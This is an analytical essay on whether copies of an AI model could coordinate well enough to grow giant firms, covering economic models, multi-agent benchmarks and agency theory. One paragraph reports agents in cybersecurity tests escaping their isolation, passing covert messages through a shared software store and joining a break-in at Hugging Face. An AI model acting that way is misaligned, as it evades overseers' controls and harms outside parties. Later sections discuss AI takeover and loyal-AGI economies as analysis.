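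Bloom and colleagues tested Garicano's idea on manufacturing plants in the United States and Europe. They asked how much say plant managers had over hiring, investment, new products and marketing. Managers had more say in plants with enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that gathers a company's data on orders, stocks, machines and finances in one system. They had less say in plants with an intranet, an internal network that makes it easier to communicate with headquarters. Both differences were about 0.19 standard deviations and in the direction the theory implies.

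Firms that already wanted to decentralize might have been more likely to buy ERP. To check whether this explained the link between ERP and autonomy, Bloom and colleagues used firms' distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP supplier, has its headquarters. Continental European firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and estimates based on distance still linked ERP to greater autonomy. A similar check using differences in telecommunications prices supported the finding on intranets. They admitted that both checks were statistically weaker than they would have liked.

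The study has less evidence on firm size. Firms with ERP were more likely to have several plants, which suggests that headquarters could oversee more of them. Managers also supervised more people directly where computers helped production workers design and make parts. The effect of intranets on the number of people a manager supervised was unclear, as we would expect from the example of the database and the faster questions.

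Other evidence shows that hierarchies have become flatter, but it does not settle whether firms become larger. Among about 300 large American firms, the average number of managers reporting to the chief executive rose from 4.4 in 1986 to 7.2 in 1999. Ewens and Giroud found that firms removed layers after they adopted AI. A firm can lose layers because each manager supervises more people or because it employs fewer people. The century-long rise in American corporate concentration is consistent with either a fall in organizing costs or larger economies of scale in production.

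### Human limits and limits in the work itself

Many of these costs come from the limits of human brains. Bartlett's volunteers garbled the drawings because people see and remember imperfectly and cannot give someone else an exact copy of a memory. Lucas's best managers are scarce because nobody can copy them. In Garicano's model, a firm saves by training fewer experts because each person has to learn separately. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) attribute the decreasing returns of human organizations to limited attention and memory, knowledge that people cannot fully put into words, and employees' private career interests. They suggest that copies of an AI model might not share these constraints.

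Other coordination costs come from the work itself, so any workforce would face them. If every part of a project affects every other part, ten parts have 45 pairs to keep consistent and a hundred parts have 4,950. A shared standard can reduce this to one connection per part, as Klein and Wieczorek propose for AI agents, but somebody still has to check that the parts work together. Some steps also have to wait for others. If one worker would spend a tenth of a project on steps that must happen in order, adding equally fast workers can't cut the total time to less than a tenth of what that worker would need alone.

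As a firm adds divisions, its chief executive has less attention to give each one. The same is true of any decision-maker with a fixed capacity. A human brain cannot grow to keep up. An AI manager might add capacity by running on more chips, but it would then have to combine the results of more computation.

Limits on how many people can usefully work on a project restrict projects more than firms, because a firm can start another project. In principle, one company could own a thousand unrelated businesses and intervene only when joint action would be more profitable. It should then do at least as well as the thousand would separately, however high coordination costs were. Williamson raised this puzzle in the 1980s and explained it mainly by incentives. He argued that headquarters cannot reliably promise to leave the businesses alone, and that salaried managers do not treat a business as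 its owner would. Without such conflicts of interest, coordination costs would not prevent one owner from holding all the world's businesses, though they could still prevent one headquarters from directing all the work.

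## How well copies of an AI model work together

A firm staffed entirely by AI might avoid the coordination costs that come from the limits of human brains. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a detailed case for this in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about companies in which AIs at least as capable as people do every job, including management. He was only 25% sure that his picture was roughly right. Each step of his argument relies on an assumption that could fail.

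### Patel's fully automated firm

A human firm has to find and train each skilled worker separately. An AI firm could train one AI worker and run as many copies as it could afford, all with the same skill, judgment and unwritten know-how. Patel imagines Google with a million software engineers as good as Jeff Dean, one of its most celebrated programmers. The firm would spread the cost of training over all the copies, so it could afford to give them far deeper expertise than any person has.

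This step assumes that computing power is cheap and that the copies have enough useful work to do. The first assumption is plausible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, has been growing about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would let developers run ten billion copies for each one they can run today, though more capable models may need more computing power per copy.

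Patel would also copy whole teams, such as the early staff of SpaceX, and give each copy its own project. That works if the original team succeeded because its members' skills complemented each other. If it was lucky, or early to a new market, its copies may do no better than other teams.

Copying managers matters most for the size of firms. Patel would replace Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive. In Lucas's model, where one manager with *m* employees produces *xm*^θ, a firm with *k* copies of that manager, each in charge of *m* employees, would produce *kxm*^θ. Doubling both the managers and the employees would double output, so returns to scale would be constant and the limit on firm size would disappear. But *k* separate firms, each with one rented copy and *m* employees, would produce just as much. One giant firm could undersell them only if its copies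 were more productive working together than separately.

Patel expects that gain to come from better communication. Because copies of a model have identical weights, one copy could in principle send another its internal representations (the numbers that encode what it is working on) without putting them into words. He concludes that there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". If he is right, the fraction of a manager's intentions that survives each handover in Williamson's formula would be close to 1. Imas and colleagues point out that even without such a channel, copies can pass on an entire codebase or a full record of their work.

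Exact copying prevents garbling, but the receiving copy can attend to only so much at once. Suppose the limit is a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and a hundred copies have each filled it. No copy can take in the work of all hundred, so some of them have to write summaries and decide what to leave out. In a footnote, Patel himself suggests that AI firms may want to keep a bottleneck in their communication, because compressing a message forces the sender to work out what matters.

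The last step is a central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It would send out specialized copies of itself and absorb everything they learned, through summaries, shared representations or direct changes to its weights. Summaries lose detail, and changing the weights is risky because training a neural network on new material can damage what it learned before. Developers also have no established way to combine what thousands of copies have learned separately into one model.

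A central AI would also struggle with the volume of its agents' work. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens for a mathematical proof announced in September 2026, according to *Noam Brown* (Patel 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher. The average agent used about 41 tokens a second, so a central AI following all of the work as it happened would have had to read about 410,000 tokens a second.

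Patel thought automated firms would probably grow much larger than today's firms. He did not think they would inevitably merge into one, because a firm's internal plans can drift from reality unless profits and losses correct them.

### The tests of 2025

Early tests of agent teams gave much worse results. Mert Cemri and colleagues first studied 150 tasks in five open-source frameworks for running agents together, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). They later extended the study to more than 1,600 records of agents' work in seven frameworks. The tasks included programming and mathematics, and many of the agents ran on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o. The teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the framework.

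Those figures have no single-agent baseline, so they don't show how many failures coordination causes, though people often cite them for that. An agent working alone might have failed just as often. Cemri and colleagues traced the failures to poor specifications and weak checking as well as to misunderstandings between agents, and a single agent can also fail at a badly specified task. They expected better models to solve only part of the problem. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them as saying that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed.

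*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and giving teams and single agents the same total number of tokens. On a test of sequential planning, in which each action changes what the agent can do next, teams did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions at the same time, a team with a coordinator did 80% better than a single agent, and a team without one did 57% better (Fortune, 2025).

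Kim and colleagues also measured how much errors multiplied in the records of the agents' work. Compared with a score of 1 for a single agent, agents that worked separately and never checked each other scored 17.2, and a team with a coordinator scored 4.4. The separate agents did not necessarily give 17 times as many wrong answers, and teams of separate agents still beat single agents at financial analysis.

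Communication also added overhead, as doubling the number of agents roughly tripled the number of turns they took. The token budget averaged only 4,800 per trial, which would leave each member of a four-agent team 1,200 tokens to think and send messages. OpenAI's 10,000 agents averaged 13 million tokens each. The 2025 results therefore come from weaker models with very small token budgets and are a poor guide to what teams can do now. The contrast between sequential planning and financial analysis is more likely to last, because it depends on the task rather than the model.

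### What an extra agent adds

Newer models need less help organizing themselves. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people would have to design agent teams as carefully as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he admitted that he had been wrong and that AI can learn to organize work as it has learned other skills. Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler placed agents in a shared simulated world, in an experiment that Downes (2026) summarizes in *SwarmWorld*. Some agents became explorers, builders or maintainers without being assigned those roles. Interaction helped most when the agents had to build up and maintain a body of technology, and less when they only had to find one record-setting design.

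The philosopher Toby Ord compared using more agents with letting a single agent think for longer. He estimated that using ten times as many agents improves performance only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). By the same estimates, *n* agents that each use *t* tokens perform about as well as one agent that uses *n*^λ × *t* tokens, where λ is between 0.48 and 0.68. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because it measures how much researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way.

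For the same result, the team finishes *n*^λ times as fast as one agent but uses *n*^(1 − λ) times as many tokens:

| Agents | With λ at 0.48 | With λ at 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 times as fast, 2.1 times the tokens | 2.6 times as fast, 1.6 times the tokens |
| 100 | 9 times as fast, 11 times the tokens | 23 times as fast, 4.4 times the tokens |
| 10,000 | 83 times as fast, 120 times the tokens | 525 times as fast, 19 times the tokens |

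The bottom row is an extrapolation. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, told Patel that there isn't yet good science on teams of that size. The exponent may rise as developers find better ways to run teams. Epoch AI argues that forecasts of automated research should track both how much research effort is available and how quickly technology improves our ability to use more of it at once.

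Imas and colleagues treat Ord's range as evidence that AI organizations still have strongly decreasing returns to scale, though they note that the range leaves out the value of finishing sooner. A more basic reason for caution is that Ord's estimates are for many agents working on the same problem. A firm with 10,000 agents can give them 10,000 separate jobs, and its last agent may then be as productive as its first. So λ limits how much a firm can speed up one project, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the firm can become.

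OpenAI's run with 10,000 agents shows why a firm might pay for speed. It solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But according to a Chinese account of the interview, 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Brown gave using many agents at most 10% of the credit for the proof and thought it succeeded mainly because of a very strong general model. Imas and colleagues cite his estimate as if it covered recent breakthroughs in general, but in this account he was talking about one proof.

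Ord's rule implies that 10,000 agents working for 88 hours accomplish as much as one agent working for between ten months and five years. A single agent that could sustain a line of thought that long might also have found the proof, but OpenAI would have had to wait months or years for it. Brown could therefore be right that the model deserves most of the credit, even though running many agents at once saved a great deal of time.

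Brown also described losses from duplicated work and from splitting the context among agents, so that no agent had all of it. The agents still divided up the work, reviewed one another's results and formed a hierarchy. Training them to do this is difficult. Imas and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers found that agents trained in groups easily settle into working independently.

### Work that is easy to divide and check

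The Navier–Stokes agents worked under favourable conditions. According to 许, Brown described mathematics as a field with clear goals and easily verified results, where progress depends mainly on thinking. He contrasted it with machine-learning research, where agents have to wait for experiments that often must run one after another.

Checking is easiest if someone formalizes the proof, which means rewriting it in a language so exact that a program can check every step. AI can already do this on a large scale. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, many of them formalized. Formalization is also unusually easy to divide among agents. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks in which an agent can't begin a step until its prerequisites are complete, so extra agents have nothing to do when few steps are ready.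 In a formal proof, however, one agent can use a lemma (an intermediate result) while another is still proving it. The agents lose work only if the lemma turns out to be false or badly stated.

The checking program also solves much of the communication problem. To use a lemma, an agent needs its exact statement, but not its proof or any evidence that the agent that proved it is reliable. A faulty proof fails the check before other agents can build on it, which prevents the kind of error amplification that Kim and colleagues measured. People still have to confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intended, but that is a small part of the work.

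OpenAI's 10,000 agents probably also benefited from having a clear goal and a result that others could verify. These advantages cannot fully explain their success, because mathematics was just as easy to check when AI models were much worse at it.

Some commercial work resembles formalization. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. In such a project, tests can show whether each translated part behaves like the original. Choosing next year's products is harder to check, because a company learns whether it chose well only after it tries to sell them. It is also harder to divide into parts, since a product's design, price and advertising all depend on each other. The Navier–Stokes run shows that thousands of agents can work together on one very hard problem, but it is weak evidence that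 copies could run a large business equally well.

### Shared blind spots

A thousand copies of a model can do more work than one copy, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes undermine a common way to make agents more reliable. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes giving the same step to several agents and relying on their consensus. Suppose each agent is wrong 5% of the time. A majority of five will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but still 5% of the time if all five get the same questions wrong.

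Most cases lie somewhere in between. When agents average their estimates of some quantity, *n* agents whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ at 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent agents, and with ρ at 0.5 they are worth about two. However many copies a firm adds, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ. Developers can lower ρ by giving copies different instructions or sources, or by adding randomness to their answers, but the copies still share whatever their training got wrong.

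Discussion between agents doesn't reliably correct such errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting test in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, agents later in a chain gave a confident forecast without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence. These are single cases, so they don't show how often agents fail in these ways.

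A much larger example comes from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared store of software and used it as a message board. Imas and colleagues report that the agents' 70,000 messages centred on false beliefs about how they were being graded. About 700 of the agents then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whatever their aims, the agents coordinated well enough to act together on a shared mistake.

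Human teams have some protection against this because their members learned different things and think in different ways. Imas and colleagues cite research by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem solvers beat groups of the ablest individuals, whose blind spots overlapped. The differences that make people misunderstand each other also help them catch each other's mistakes. Copies with identical weights communicate more easily but lose some of that protection. Patel's central AI would make the problem worse if merging what the copies had learned also made them more alike.

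A firm that ran on copies of one model would therefore want some checks that did not depend on that model, such as proof checkers, experiments and customers' decisions to buy. It could also have another developer's model review important decisions, which would give it a reason to keep buying from a rival. But it could train several different models itself if it could afford to, so shared blind spots are a better argument for using many kinds of model than for having many owners.

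## A model in which one AI firm takes over a market

If copies of an AI model worked together well enough, adding more of them might always make a firm more productive, and the largest firm would then beat the rest. *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper by Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and colleagues, uses an economic model to work out how well the copies would have to work together for this to happen. Imas and Koh are economists at the AI developer Google DeepMind. They stress that their results are scenarios that follow from the economic model's assumptions, not forecasts.

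### Competence and coordination

The model separates two abilities that people and AI systems have in different amounts. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, and it raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination, or *y*, is the ability to work well with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

To illustrate this, the paper uses a formula for output per worker in a firm with *m* workers, who can be people or AI copies:

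L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^y × 1/(1 + m)

L is the firm's competence. The second term is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. The third is what each worker gains by building on colleagues' work, and the last is the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues. The last two combine to give (1 + m)^(y − 1), which shrinks as the firm grows if *y* is below 1.

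To find the most productive size, take the logarithm of the formula, differentiate it with respect to *m* and set the result to zero:

1.75/(1 + m)² − (1 − y)/(1 + m) = 0

The best size is therefore

m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

Competence has dropped out. Doubling L doubles output per worker in a firm of six and in a firm of twelve, so whichever was more productive before still is. Better coordination does change the best size:

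| Average coordination | Best size | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 × L |
| 0.78 | about 7 | 2.9 × L |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.9 × L |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 × L |
| 1 | no finite best size | rises towards 5.8 × L |
| above 1 | no finite best size | rises without limit |

Imas and colleagues call AI "supercooperative" if its coordination is above 1. A larger firm made up of copies of such an AI always produces more per copy than a smaller one.

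They admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, and the 1.75 is not estimated from data. Taken literally, the formula would make Walmart's 2.1 million staff the best size only if their coordination were about 0.9999992, so the absolute firm sizes it gives mean little. The threshold would still be 1 if any other positive number replaced the 1.75.

### What people gain from combining different skills

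The paper's example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores for the two tasks, which is low if either score is low. A coder working alone therefore has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5.

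Six coders produce 3.6 units each if they work separately and 5.0 each if they form a firm. In a firm of three coders and three writers, each person produces 13.8 units. Merging all twelve specialists into one firm would lower output per person to 13.2 units, because the best firm size is six when coordination is 0.75.

The coordinators score 1 at both tasks, so they would come last in any individual test, but their coordination is 0.97. Adding one coordinator to each team raises the team's average coordination to 0.78 and its best size to seven. The two teams then produce 182 units in total, up from 165 without them.

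Imas and colleagues call the gain from complementary skills "mosaic intelligence". This gain lets a team of people beat an AI that outperforms the average person, because every copy of the AI has the same weaknesses.

There is some evidence for this gain outside the model. According to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), the three researchers tested 100 people in six domains, including mathematics, science and culture. Pairs with complementary skills did 32% better than random pairs. That is much less than the nearly threefold rise in competence in the example, though many random pairs already complement each other a little. The report also says that a person's score in one domain hardly predicted their score in another, which is surprising because psychologists usually find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If workers'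 skills are more closely related than this test suggests, complementary teams have less to gain.

### Four kinds of AI

In the example, firms can run as many AI copies as they like at a cost of 1 each, while people won't work for less than 0.25. Firms sell in two markets, one large and one niche. The large market has so many buyers that the 14 people could never meet all the demand, and its price before AI is 0.30 a unit. Buyers in the niche market would take at most 200 units, even for free.

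Imas and colleagues then introduce four kinds of AI. Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) at least matches the average of the 14 people when each is measured individually. Supercompetent AI beats everyone at both tasks, supercooperative AI crosses the coordination threshold, and superintelligence does both. The brackets list the AI's score at each task, followed by its coordination.

| Kind of AI | Large market | Niche market | Specialists' wage | Coordinators' wage |
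|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two human firms of seven | No firms | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI (1.69, 0.78) | Many small AI firms, and all 14 people | Small AI firms | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Supercompetent (12, 0.78) | Many small AI firms, some with a human coordinator | Two human firms of six, and some AI | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Supercooperative (1.69, 1.60) | One giant AI firm | Human firms and mixed firms | 0.41 | 0.25, with about half out of work |
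| Superintelligence (12, 1.05) | One giant AI firm | Two human firms of six, and some AI | 0.27 | Both out of work |

With minimal AGI, a firm of seven copies makes 4.95 units per copy, so each unit costs 0.20. Anyone can start another such firm, and competition pushes the price down from 0.30 to 0.20. Each worker on a human team still produces far more than a copy does, so everyone keeps their job, but what the workers make sells for a third less. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

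Each copy of the supercompetent AI makes 35 units, and the price falls below 0.03. Firms that use it still have only about seven copies, because competence does not change the best size for a firm. The specialists move to the niche market, and the coordinators now earn more than the specialists. In the model, a firm that uses AI pays a person the cost of one copy, adjusted for how much better or worse the person is than a copy at each task and at coordination. The coordinators are much worse than copies at the tasks, but they help the copies around them produce more.

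These wages are expressed as multiples of the cost of running one copy, so the fall may look worse than it is. A specialist's wage of 0.39 buys about 14 units of the product, as much as a wage of 4.15 bought before AI. Whether people would be poorer depends on how far the prices of other things, such as housing, also fall.

With supercooperative AI, one giant firm supplies the large market even though its copies are no better at coding or writing than minimal AGI. The coordinators lose their advantage because the AI does what they were good at. In the example, this AI has a coordination of 1.60, far above the threshold. At that level, doubling the size of a large firm raises output per copy by about half.

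### Why a giant firm needs a large market

The output of a large AI-only firm with *m* copies is roughly proportional to *m*^y, so the number of copies it needs to produce Q units is proportional to Q^(1/y). If *k* equal firms split the same output, they need *k*^(1 − 1/y) times as many copies in total as one firm would. When *y* is 1.60, two firms need 30% more copies than one, so a single firm can undersell them. As the market grows, the single firm's cost per unit tends towards zero, and nobody else can earn a living in that market.

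In the niche market, a firm cannot sell enough to benefit much from its size. Fewer than four copies of a superintelligent AI could supply the whole niche, at a cost of about 0.0195 a unit. The twelve specialists together make 165 units and would each accept a wage as low as 0.25, or about 0.018 a unit. Because they can be slightly cheaper than the AI, they keep most of the niche, at a wage just above their minimum.

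A small market protects human firms only if people will work cheaply enough. In the example, the human firms survive because people will work for a quarter of the cost of an AI copy. If people would not work for less than 1, the cost of a copy, each unit from the human firms would cost at least 0.073 and AI would win the niche too.

Imas and colleagues use this higher minimum of 1 to study how people lose their jobs. In one case, AI has a score of 4 at both tasks while its coordination gradually improves. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms, and the number of specialists in work drops from twelve to zero. In another, people and AI already work in the same firm, and AI's task scores rise from 3 to 3.4. That firm gradually cuts its specialists from 4.6 to none. (The model allows fractions of a person or a firm.)

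When the human firms collapse in the first case, the best AI firm has only about 11 copies, so people could lose all their work to AI while the market remains divided among many small firms. With superintelligence, one firm supplies the large market, but all the specialists have jobs. Evidence that AI is replacing workers is therefore not evidence that one firm is taking over.

### The general results

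The paper's general model replaces the illustrative formula with broader assumptions. One is that a very large firm's output grows in proportion to *m*^γ, where γ (gamma) plays the same role as *y*. Economists' usual models of automation are the special case with constant returns to scale, where firm size does not matter.

The main theorem on concentration describes what happens as the market grows without limit. If γ is below 1 for AI-only firms, each firm's share of output shrinks towards zero, because the industry expands by adding firms of limited size. If γ is above 1, almost all output comes from firms large enough to supply the whole market. The theorem does not cover a γ of exactly 1.

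According to a second theorem, the industry that creates the largest total surplus survives. Total surplus is the value of the output to buyers minus the cost of producing it. If one giant firm can produce the same goods with fewer resources than many small ones, the giant survives in the model.

How firms grow depends on whether AI or people coordinate better. If AI is already better, though still below the threshold, improving it raises each firm's best size. Larger firms have more use for coordination, so they replace people with AI, which raises their average coordination and lets them grow further. If people are still better, replacing them with AI slows the firm's growth.

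Past the threshold, the number of copies in the giant firm can start to fall. Demand for the product is limited, and fewer copies can meet it if they work together better. The firm may then supply the whole market with a smaller workforce than some human firms have, so counting workers wouldn't reveal its dominance.

### How sharp the threshold is

In *Organizing Intelligence*, an economy close to the threshold can reorganize after an improvement in coordination too small for any benchmark to detect. But the paper acknowledges that this sudden jump is a result for the limit of an infinitely large market and may not occur in a finite one. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a companion essay, also presents coordination thresholds as the trigger for economic transformation.

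The formula itself suggests a softer threshold. If coordination is 1.01, splitting a large market between two equal firms raises the total cost by 0.7%. At 1.05, the split raises it by about 3%, which many buyers would pay to avoid depending on one supplier.

The limit on firm size is just as weak below the threshold. With coordination of 0.97, the best size for a firm is 57 copies, but a firm with 1,000 copies produces only 5.5% less per copy. Any other advantage of size, such as a discount on chips or a well-known brand, could easily outweigh that. Giant firms could therefore appear before AI reaches the threshold, and they might not appear even after it does.

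A takeover also requires γ to stay above 1 at every size up to that of the whole market. If productivity per copy rose with team size up to a million copies and then fell, the market would fill with firms of about a million copies each. These firms would be hugely different from today's, but a large enough market would still have many competitors. Experiments with a few thousand agents cannot show whether the gains from size continue at such sizes.

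Current measurements are far below the threshold. Imas and colleagues use Ord's range of 0.48 to 0.68 for agents sharing one problem. With that range, the formula gives a best size of two to four copies, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's productive use of 10,000 agents.

For a better test, the researchers propose measuring how output changes with the number of identical AI copies while holding the computing power per copy fixed. They also want data on firms that count AI copies as well as staff. For now, they cite evidence that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar startups. That finding fits their account of competent AI that coordinates poorly, but it reveals little about how large those firms are in the model's sense, because nobody has counted their AI copies.

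### A giant firm without market power

Every firm in the model breaks even, including the giant. If the giant charged more than its costs, someone else could propose to replace it, with new prices, wages and payments to consumers and workers. The proposal succeeds if consumers and workers are no worse off and the proposer gains. This threat keeps the giant's profit at zero even when it has no active competitor, so despite its size it is not a hegemon.

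For this to work, a challenger must be able to rent the same AI at the same price and start at full size. A real challenger would usually start small, and increasing returns would keep its costs above the giant's until it caught up. To catch up, it would need customers to switch together or investors to cover years of losses. Increasing returns can thus make one firm the cheapest supplier and also protect it from competition once it is established.

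The model also leaves out the AI developer's profit. Firms pay for the computing power that runs the copies, but not for the AI itself. A real developer could charge much more than the cost of computing, or keep its best AI and run the giant firm itself. The industries that use AI might consist of thousands of small firms all paying one developer, or each might have one giant firm choosing among several developers. The number of firms using AI in a market is therefore a poor guide to who holds power over AI.

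### From one market to the whole economy

The assumption that every firm uses the same type of AI makes human teams look unusually versatile. If AI models had different strengths, a team of them could gain from combining those strengths, as the coders and writers do. This would help any firm with access to several models, whether it owned them or rented them from competing developers.

Firms in the model can also run unlimited copies at a constant cost. In reality chips are scarce, but a general shortage would not necessarily help small firms. It would raise computing costs for everyone, and with increasing returns, smaller firms need more copies per unit of output. A shortage would hold back the largest firm more than its rivals only if that firm's own purchases drove up the price it paid, or if suppliers rationed chips among buyers.

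The model does not include regulation. Imas and colleagues name it among the obstacles that would probably prevent a "firm singularity" in practice, along with competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts. They do not estimate how strong any of these would be.

More fundamentally, the model leaves out buying from other firms, which Coase weighed against doing the work in-house. Every firm makes the whole product itself, and workers can build only on work done within their own firm. If AI made it easy for separate firms to use each other's work, they could get many of the same gains without merging. Klein and Wieczorek predict smaller firms for this reason, though they concede that nobody has yet tested this against data on firm sizes over time.

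The model also includes no reason for one firm to run several unrelated industries. Copies that design medicines may gain a great deal from a million other copies doing the same work, but very little from a million copies that run hotels. In that case, the result would be closer to a separate Standard Oil in each large market than to a singleton. A takeover of the world economy would require gains from size that carry over from one industry to another.

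Finally, the model uses a single number, *y*, for everything that helps or hinders cooperation. It covers both how well copies share their work and whether they pursue a common objective, as Imas and colleagues suggest they can. Copies that passed on every message perfectly could still have a *y* below 1 if they worked towards different goals.

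## Conflicting interests inside organizations of people and of AI copies

Even a chief executive who understood every report would still have to get people to do what the firm needs. Employees want higher pay, easier work or a larger department, and their managers see only part of what they do. The loss caused by such conflicting aims and limited oversight is called an agency problem. Copies of an AI that shared one goal might avoid that loss, and a firm made up of them could then outgrow any human firm.

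### Why large teams shirk

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz analysed work whose result doesn't reveal who contributed what. When two people lift a crate onto a truck, nobody can tell from the loaded crate how hard each one lifted, so each can ease off and leave more of the work to the other. A monitor can watch them but may also shirk. Alchian and Demsetz proposed making the monitor the "residual claimant", who keeps the profit left after everyone else is paid. Essential Scholars (2023) contrasts this with student research groups whose leaders could not dismiss anyone. The leaders had little reason to confront classmates they would keep meeting, and some shirking continued.

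Monitoring is expensive, but Bengt Holmstrom showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no rule for dividing a team's income can replace it if the team pays out exactly what it earns.

Suppose every hour of work earns a team $40. A worker would need at least $5 to make the effort of the first hour of the day worthwhile, $10 for the second, and so on up to $40 for the eighth. Everyone should work eight hours, since $40 is enough to make each of those hours worthwhile. But if the team has four members and splits its income equally, a worker receives only $10 for each extra hour they work, and stops after two.

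| Team size | Worker's share of an extra hour | Hours each member works | Hours the team works | Each member's income minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 8 | 8 | $140 |
| 2 | $20 | 4 | 8 | $110 |
| 4 | $10 | 2 | 8 | $65 |
| 8 | $5 | 1 | 8 | $35 |

The team of eight gets no more done than one person alone. With nine members, nobody would work at all.

Unequal shares don't solve the problem, as *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) proves in full. A worker will find the eighth hour worthwhile only if skipping it costs them $40. Nobody knows who skipped it, so all eight members must lose $40 each, $320 in total. The skipped hour reduces the team's income by only $40, so the other $280 has to go to someone outside the team.

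An owner can play that part. If all eight members work full days, the team earns $2,560 and each member bears $180 of effort. The owner could pay each member $200 if the team earns the full amount, keeping the remaining $960, and pay them nothing if it falls short. Anyone who skips an hour then loses $200. Holmstrom inferred that firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships.

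But if the team misses its target by one hour, this owner loses $40 of income but saves $1,600 in pay, and so has a strong reason to hope the team fails. Everyone would also lose their wages if a machine broke. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that such harsh penalties stop working when results depend partly on luck, and that teams may then have to stay smaller than would otherwise be efficient.

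Firms with a million employees exist, so supervision, promotion and the threat of dismissal must contain much of the conflict between employees' interests and the firm's. These methods work partly because employees could work elsewhere. According to a summary of Holmstrom (1999), *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, one firm cannot regulate all trade because the right to leave gives people an incentive and protects them from abuse of power. If one firm ran the whole economy, its workers would have no other employer to go to, and it would have no outside customers.

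### Governors and generals

This problem is harder for states. If a shop manager resigned and tried to keep the shop, a court would return it to the owner. An emperor has no such court to turn to, so a governor with an army may be able to keep his province.

Alexander the Great's generals divided his empire among themselves after he died in 323 BC. In 755 An Lushan, who commanded three of Tang China's frontier armies, turned them against the emperor and later captured both capitals. The dynasty defeated the rebellion, but governors in the northeast kept the taxes they collected and passed their posts to their heirs. In the 18th century, the Mughal governors of Bengal, Hyderabad and Awadh turned their provinces into hereditary states, so the East India Company could deal with them one at a time.

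Rulers can guard against rebellion by moving officials around and splitting up armies, but a general with too few troops to rebel may also have too few to stop an invasion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people who plot together to take power have to fear each other as well as outside infiltrators, because a few of them may later overthrow the rest. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* gives the example of a movement with 60% support that strips the other 40% of their power. A faction with 31% could then do the same to the remaining 29%. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join. An AI that was one coherent agent would not face this risk, because it would have no internal factions.

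### Organizations with a single goal

Computer scientist Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that larger firms already have an advantage in many industries, but that the costs of coordinating people rise faster than the number of people and eventually cancel the gains from size. Dai argued that if every worker were an AGI loyal to the chief executive, a firm would no longer lose anything to hidden information, costly supervision or office politics, and so could become giant.

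The model by Imas and colleagues gives firms no reason to spread across industries, but one of Dai's examples does. Suppose one monopoly makes engines, another puts them in cars, and production costs nothing. At a price of *p* thousand dollars, buyers want 12 − *p* cars. If the firms are separate, each adds its own markup. The engine sells for $6,000 and the car for $9,000, and the firms sell three cars for a combined profit of $27,000. A merged firm would charge $6,000, sell six cars and make $36,000, so both buyers and owners would gain. The two firms could get the same result without merging if the engine maker charged a fixed fee and supplied engines at cost. The gain also depends on the industries' products being used together, so it gives a hotel chain no reason to buy a drug company.

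Still, Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. He thought some countries might nationalize their whole economies and put them under one AGI to outcompete the rest. His argument covers only costs that come from conflicting values, so managers would still have limited attention, and some work would still have to happen in sequence. But loyal copies would remove most of what Williamson thought stops one owner from running a thousand businesses as profitably as a thousand owners would.

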